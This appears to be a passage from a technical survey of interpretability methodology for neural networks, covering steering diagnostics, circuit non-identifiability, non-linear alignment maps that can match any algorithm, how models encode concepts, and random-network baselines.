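| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair came from the opposing heads. In the largest model, freezing the backup heads increased the damage by 0.30, even though the direct contributions of all the remaining heads had risen by only 0.07 in total. So a small net change can hide an important response, possibly because other changes partly cancel it.

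Freezing does not recover the ablated heads' "true" effect. A frozen head keeps the output it computed before the ablation, and that output may never occur naturally together with the ablated state. In the largest model, the fall with both groups frozen was larger than the direct contribution that the ablation had removed.

### Reading a null result

An edit that moves a state along a direction can also fail for reasons unrelated to backups. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, divide the effect of a small edit into three factors. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Let v be the direction of the edit, and Jv the change it produces in each token's score. Then

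change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

**Capacity**, σ(Jv), measures how strongly the edit changes the model's scores, whatever the concept. A low value means the edit has little effect on the output in this context.

**Responsiveness**, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is one half, but only 0.01 when P is 1 in 10,000. A low value means that the concept is either very unlikely or almost certain after the prompt. A different prompt or measure may then give a different result. For example, an edit that triples a probability of 0.0001 barely changes the probability but raises the log odds by about 1.1.

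**Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), measures whether the changes favour the concept's tokens. If capacity is high but alignment is near zero, the edit is changing something other than the concept. If alignment is negative, the edit suppresses the concept.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering had 84 per cent less effect when capacity was low and 95 per cent less when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect. For small edits, this pattern follows from the formula. The experiments show that it also holds for actual steering.

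The factors can differ between positions in the same prompt. In one example, researchers steered a model towards "green" on the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the final position, but alignment was only 0.14 there and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word. Someone who steered only at the final position might wrongly conclude that the direction had little to do with the colour.

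Later components may use a direction even if its capacity is zero. Capacity, like the effect of whole-state patching, is a net effect, so the effects of two routes to the output may have cancelled. In that case, moving the state while freezing a component on one route at its original output would reveal the effect of the other route. The edit would still have no effect if no later component used the direction.

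## Do successful interventions single out one account of what the model computes?

An explanation can pass every test a researcher runs, even though a rival explanation might have passed the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input x into two components, a and b, and outputs a OR b. A common test of a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check that the output stays the same. Here a alone, b alone, and both together all pass. To tell them apart, we can set one component to 1 while x is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but a circuit without that component would output 0.

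| Circuit | Reproduces the unedited output | Right after setting a to 1 | Right after setting b to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | yes | yes | no |
| b alone | yes | no | yes |
| a and b | yes | yes | yes |

Only the circuit with both components passes all three tests. A preference for small circuits would have excluded it without deciding between the other two, which are symmetric. The necessary interventions are easy to identify in this network. In a large model, some redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

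### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a check of every candidate explanation for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and had learned the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". A full explanation has to name the gates and the neurons that compute them.

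The researchers tried every possible sub-network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 per cent. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

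They then trained many networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers. The table gives the median number of explanations, leaving out networks for which they found none.

| Search | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

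The circuit-first counts are too low in that the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. But the counts also exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because two circuits count as separate explanations even if they differ by a single connection or implement the same algorithm in different neurons. The more serious finding is that one network perfectly matched two different algorithms, so testing only one of them would have given no sign of the other.

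Language models might have fewer rival explanations than these tiny networks, because they have to do many things at once. When the researchers trained a network on several gates together, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. To keep the search feasible, those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about networks of ordinary width.

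### How a translation can do the computing

These searches matched the algorithm's variables with groups of neurons. DAS rotates the state first, and in principle the alignment map could be any invertible function. An example in Geiger and colleagues' *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows the danger of allowing any such function.

The task is again to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. Imagine a circuit that stores only two values, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is whether the first pair is equal. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and copies to the output. The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair is equal, but we can infer it, because the second pair is equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. We can therefore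 describe the circuit by the variables "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" without losing any information.

Suppose the first pair is equal and the second is not, so that D₁ is true and D₂ is false. We swap in "first pair unequal" from another input and keep "second pair unequal". Translating this back into the circuit's own variables sets D₁ to false and D₂ to true. The circuit then outputs "true", as the algorithm does when both pairs are unequal. But D₁ has no influence on this circuit's output. The translation computed the new answer and wrote it into D₂.

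### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no restriction on the alignment map, this trick works almost without limit. Take any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. Some alignment map then makes every interchange intervention produce the output that the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

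1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one. This holds for texts, which are finite strings of tokens.
2. Different inputs give different states in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
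4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The unedited network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. In a simplified version with two coordinates, each possible sentence gets its own number, say 17 for "the boy with the keys" and 42 for "the boys with the key". The map gives their states the new coordinates (17, 17) and (42, 42), so either coordinate alone identifies the sentence. The first coordinate will stand for the algorithm's variable, which is whether the subject is singular or plural, and the second is spare.

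Swapping the first coordinate from sentence 42 into sentence 17 gives (42, 17), a mixture that belongs to no sentence. We can still run the algorithm on it, taking the subject's number from sentence 42 and the rest from sentence 17, and the answer is "open". The map must translate (42, 17) back into an ordinary hidden state, and we are free to choose one from which the later layers output "open". There are uncountably many such states and only countably many mixtures, so we never have to use a state twice and the map stays invertible.

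This map is an enormous look-up table that runs the algorithm itself, and a map like it would work equally well for an absurd algorithm. For example, an algorithm could store whether the sentence has an even number of letters, then give the right verb if the stored value is correct and the wrong verb if it isn't. This algorithm is always right on unedited sentences, and it would also have an IIA of 100 per cent, given a suitable map, in any network that meets the conditions.

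Requiring edited states to stay close to natural ones would not prevent this. The map could translate (42, 17) into a state very close to that of an ordinary sentence with the verb "open", and the later layers would give the same answer.

### Perfect scores for models that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly complex maps, using neural networks that are invertible by design, and measured IIA on examples not used in training.

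They first tested a small network that had learned the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the two equalities are easiest to find early in the network. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Simpler maps did better as the network's training went on.

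They then tested the two-name task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters ever learn the task. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100 per cent.

The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA from the start, before the model had learned anything. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

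These perfect scores are probably consistent with the fifth condition, that the network must solve the task, because IIA counts only runs with an intervention. In those runs, the map can translate the mixed coordinates into whichever state gives the right answer. Without an intervention, the map translates the state into new coordinates and straight back, so it can't correct a wrong answer. A model that fails the task therefore fails to match the algorithm on unedited inputs, but IIA leaves those failures out. Interpreting a model's IIA therefore requires knowing its accuracy on unedited inputs.

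Sutter and colleagues could not learn every match, even with the non-linear map. For one algorithm for comparing pairs, which stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50 per cent. They could raise it above 99 per cent on the training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but not when there were 1.28 million. They also tested five more training runs of the largest Pythia model and failed to find a good map for one of them, and they suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. An experiment may therefore fail to find a match because of the map rather than the model.

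### Ruling out maps that do the work themselves

Testing on new kinds of input has so far given the clearest separation between trained and randomly initialised models. The main experiments with names used new test sentences but reused the names used to train the maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where rotations also worked reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model relied on something the model itself had learned.

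The result is promising, but it comes from one task and one size of model. It also doesn't rule out other accounts, since two different algorithms could both carry over to new names. If they predict different effects for an intervention on those names, we can run another experiment to decide between them.

Most researchers instead restrict the map to linear functions, as DAS does. This excludes the translation in the example with D₁ and D₂. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the variable "second pair equal" is D₁ times D₂, which no linear function can compute. A common argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information.

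The restriction is an assumption about how models encode concepts, so a high IIA under it can't be strong evidence for that assumption. A low IIA is ambiguous too, as with the carried digit in MIB. In some of the Pythia experiments, rotations reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the solution.

Another option is to count a map's complexity against it and report how IIA changes as the map becomes more powerful. Researchers who used probes had the same problem. Besides control tasks, they proposed measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe and plotting accuracy against complexity, but they never agreed on the right trade-off between the two. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set it for alignment maps.

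A curve would still be more useful than a single score. We learn almost nothing about the 410-million-parameter model from an eight-layer map with an IIA of 100 per cent, because such a map scores nearly as well at every stage of training. A one-layer map with the same score is better evidence, because it reaches that score only after training.

### How do models encode concepts?

The case for restricting the map would be stronger if we knew how models encode concepts. A good deal of evidence supports linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and grammar. But most of these studies assumed linearity, so they show that linear encodings are common but don't rule out other kinds.

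A concept may also need more than one dimension. In 2025, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. A subspace interchange can still copy the whole plane containing the circle. Geiger and colleagues describe such features as multi-dimensional but still linear.

Researchers have found clearly non-linear encodings in smaller models. Csordás and co-workers (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks used a vector's direction to encode a symbol and its length to encode the symbol's position in the sequence, so vectors with the same direction but different lengths could represent the same symbol at different positions. Another group reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but others later found a linear description.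 In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Nearly all searches had used linear methods, however, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against such encodings than it may seem.

Sparse autoencoders produce features without reference to any proposed algorithm, but which features they produce depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. Some features in the larger dictionaries contained information that the smaller ones had missed. Other features were combinations, such as one for Einstein that split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A researcher who edits "the Einstein feature" is therefore editing a unit that may not exist at another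 dictionary size.

The simplest candidates are the network's own neurons, which need no learned map. Most researchers had given up on them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Two findings from autumn 2026 challenge that view. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic reports in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

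If these findings hold for other models, researchers will need flexible maps less, and so have less opportunity to build the answer into the map. They would still have to find out which neurons work together, because many neurons can share a function even if each has only one. Using only neurons would not guarantee a unique explanation either, since the exhaustive searches for XOR considered only neurons and found 159 perfect matches for two algorithms.

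### When data can determine the concepts

Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover the factors underlying complex data, such as the shape and colour of the objects in a picture. Its theorems give conditions under which only one set of factors fits the data. Without extra information about how the factors vary, many sets usually fit equally well.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove a result for concepts that correspond to directions. Each observation x is a function of hidden factors z. The function may be very complicated, but different values of z must give different observations. A concept with direction a has the value a·z for that observation. Researchers have one general dataset and several filtered ones, each favouring certain values of one or more concepts. For example, one filtered dataset might contain mostly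 pictures of dark red objects. The filter may be imprecise, but its errors must follow a normal distribution.

Under these conditions, n + 2 datasets are typically enough to determine n concepts, however many other factors there are. For 5 concepts among 1,000 factors, 7 datasets are typically enough, whereas most earlier theorems would require about 1,000. The data determine the concepts only up to their order, scale and zero point, because nothing in the data shows which concept to list first or what units to measure each one in.

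The concepts may be correlated in the general dataset, but the filters have to treat them separately. For any two concepts, there must be a dataset that filters on one and not the other, and another that does the reverse. The grammar example shows why. Let c be the subject's number and d the nearby noun's number, both as continuous quantities, and suppose that every filter that selects for one also selects for the other. If a filter favours the values c₀ and d₀, the chance that it keeps a sentence depends only on

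(c − c₀)² + (d − d₀)²

This is a squared distance in a plane, and it stays the same if we rotate the axes. The quantities (c + d)/√2 and (c − d)/√2 therefore fit all the datasets exactly as well as c and d do. The two concepts would then be how plural the phrase is overall and how much its nouns differ in number. As with the earlier sentence pairs in which both nouns changed together, more data of the same kind would not help us choose between the two accounts.

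The theorem concerns representations learned from suitable datasets, and the hidden states of an existing language model need not meet its conditions. Rajendran and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with two to four concepts, where the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Their experiment on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters did not test the theorem. They assumed that the model already encoded truth linearly, and used their framework to design a new steering method. The method produced a small gain in accuracy on a test of truthfulness, from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for ordinary difference-of-means steering.

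### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many small regions that some passed by chance, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after that study, argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Besides alignment maps, it cites a 2025 study by Heap and co-workers, in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

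The paper recommends applying the same method to randomised versions of the network. If B random networks serve as the comparison, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on probes, with 100 random networks for each task. At every layer of BERT, probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than chance, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the word vectors at the input already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the locations of places. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the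 end of the network, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

BERT's states can still contain information about sentiment despite these results, because words such as "terrible" carry it from the start and random layers pass much of it on. The comparison measures what the trained layers add. The test on film reviews used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

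Researchers can apply the same test to interventions, and it is at least as important for IIA. Suppose a trained model and 20 random ones all score 100 per cent with a powerful alignment map. Then p is 21/21, or 1, and the trained model's perfect score is no evidence that it learned the algorithm. If the trained model beats all 20 on new names, p falls to 1/21, or about 0.048.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, while randomising one block tests whether that block matters. Partly trained models can show when a structure appeared. A random rotation of the states can test a claim about single neurons, but it is useless for an ordinary linear probe because the probe can learn to undo the rotation.

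A random baseline can expose a method that would find its explanation in any network, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both match the trained network and fail on random ones. For such cases, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. In the network that computes a OR b, a researcher who has only looked at unedited outputs should report that either component would be enough, rather than present the first circuit the search found as the mechanism.
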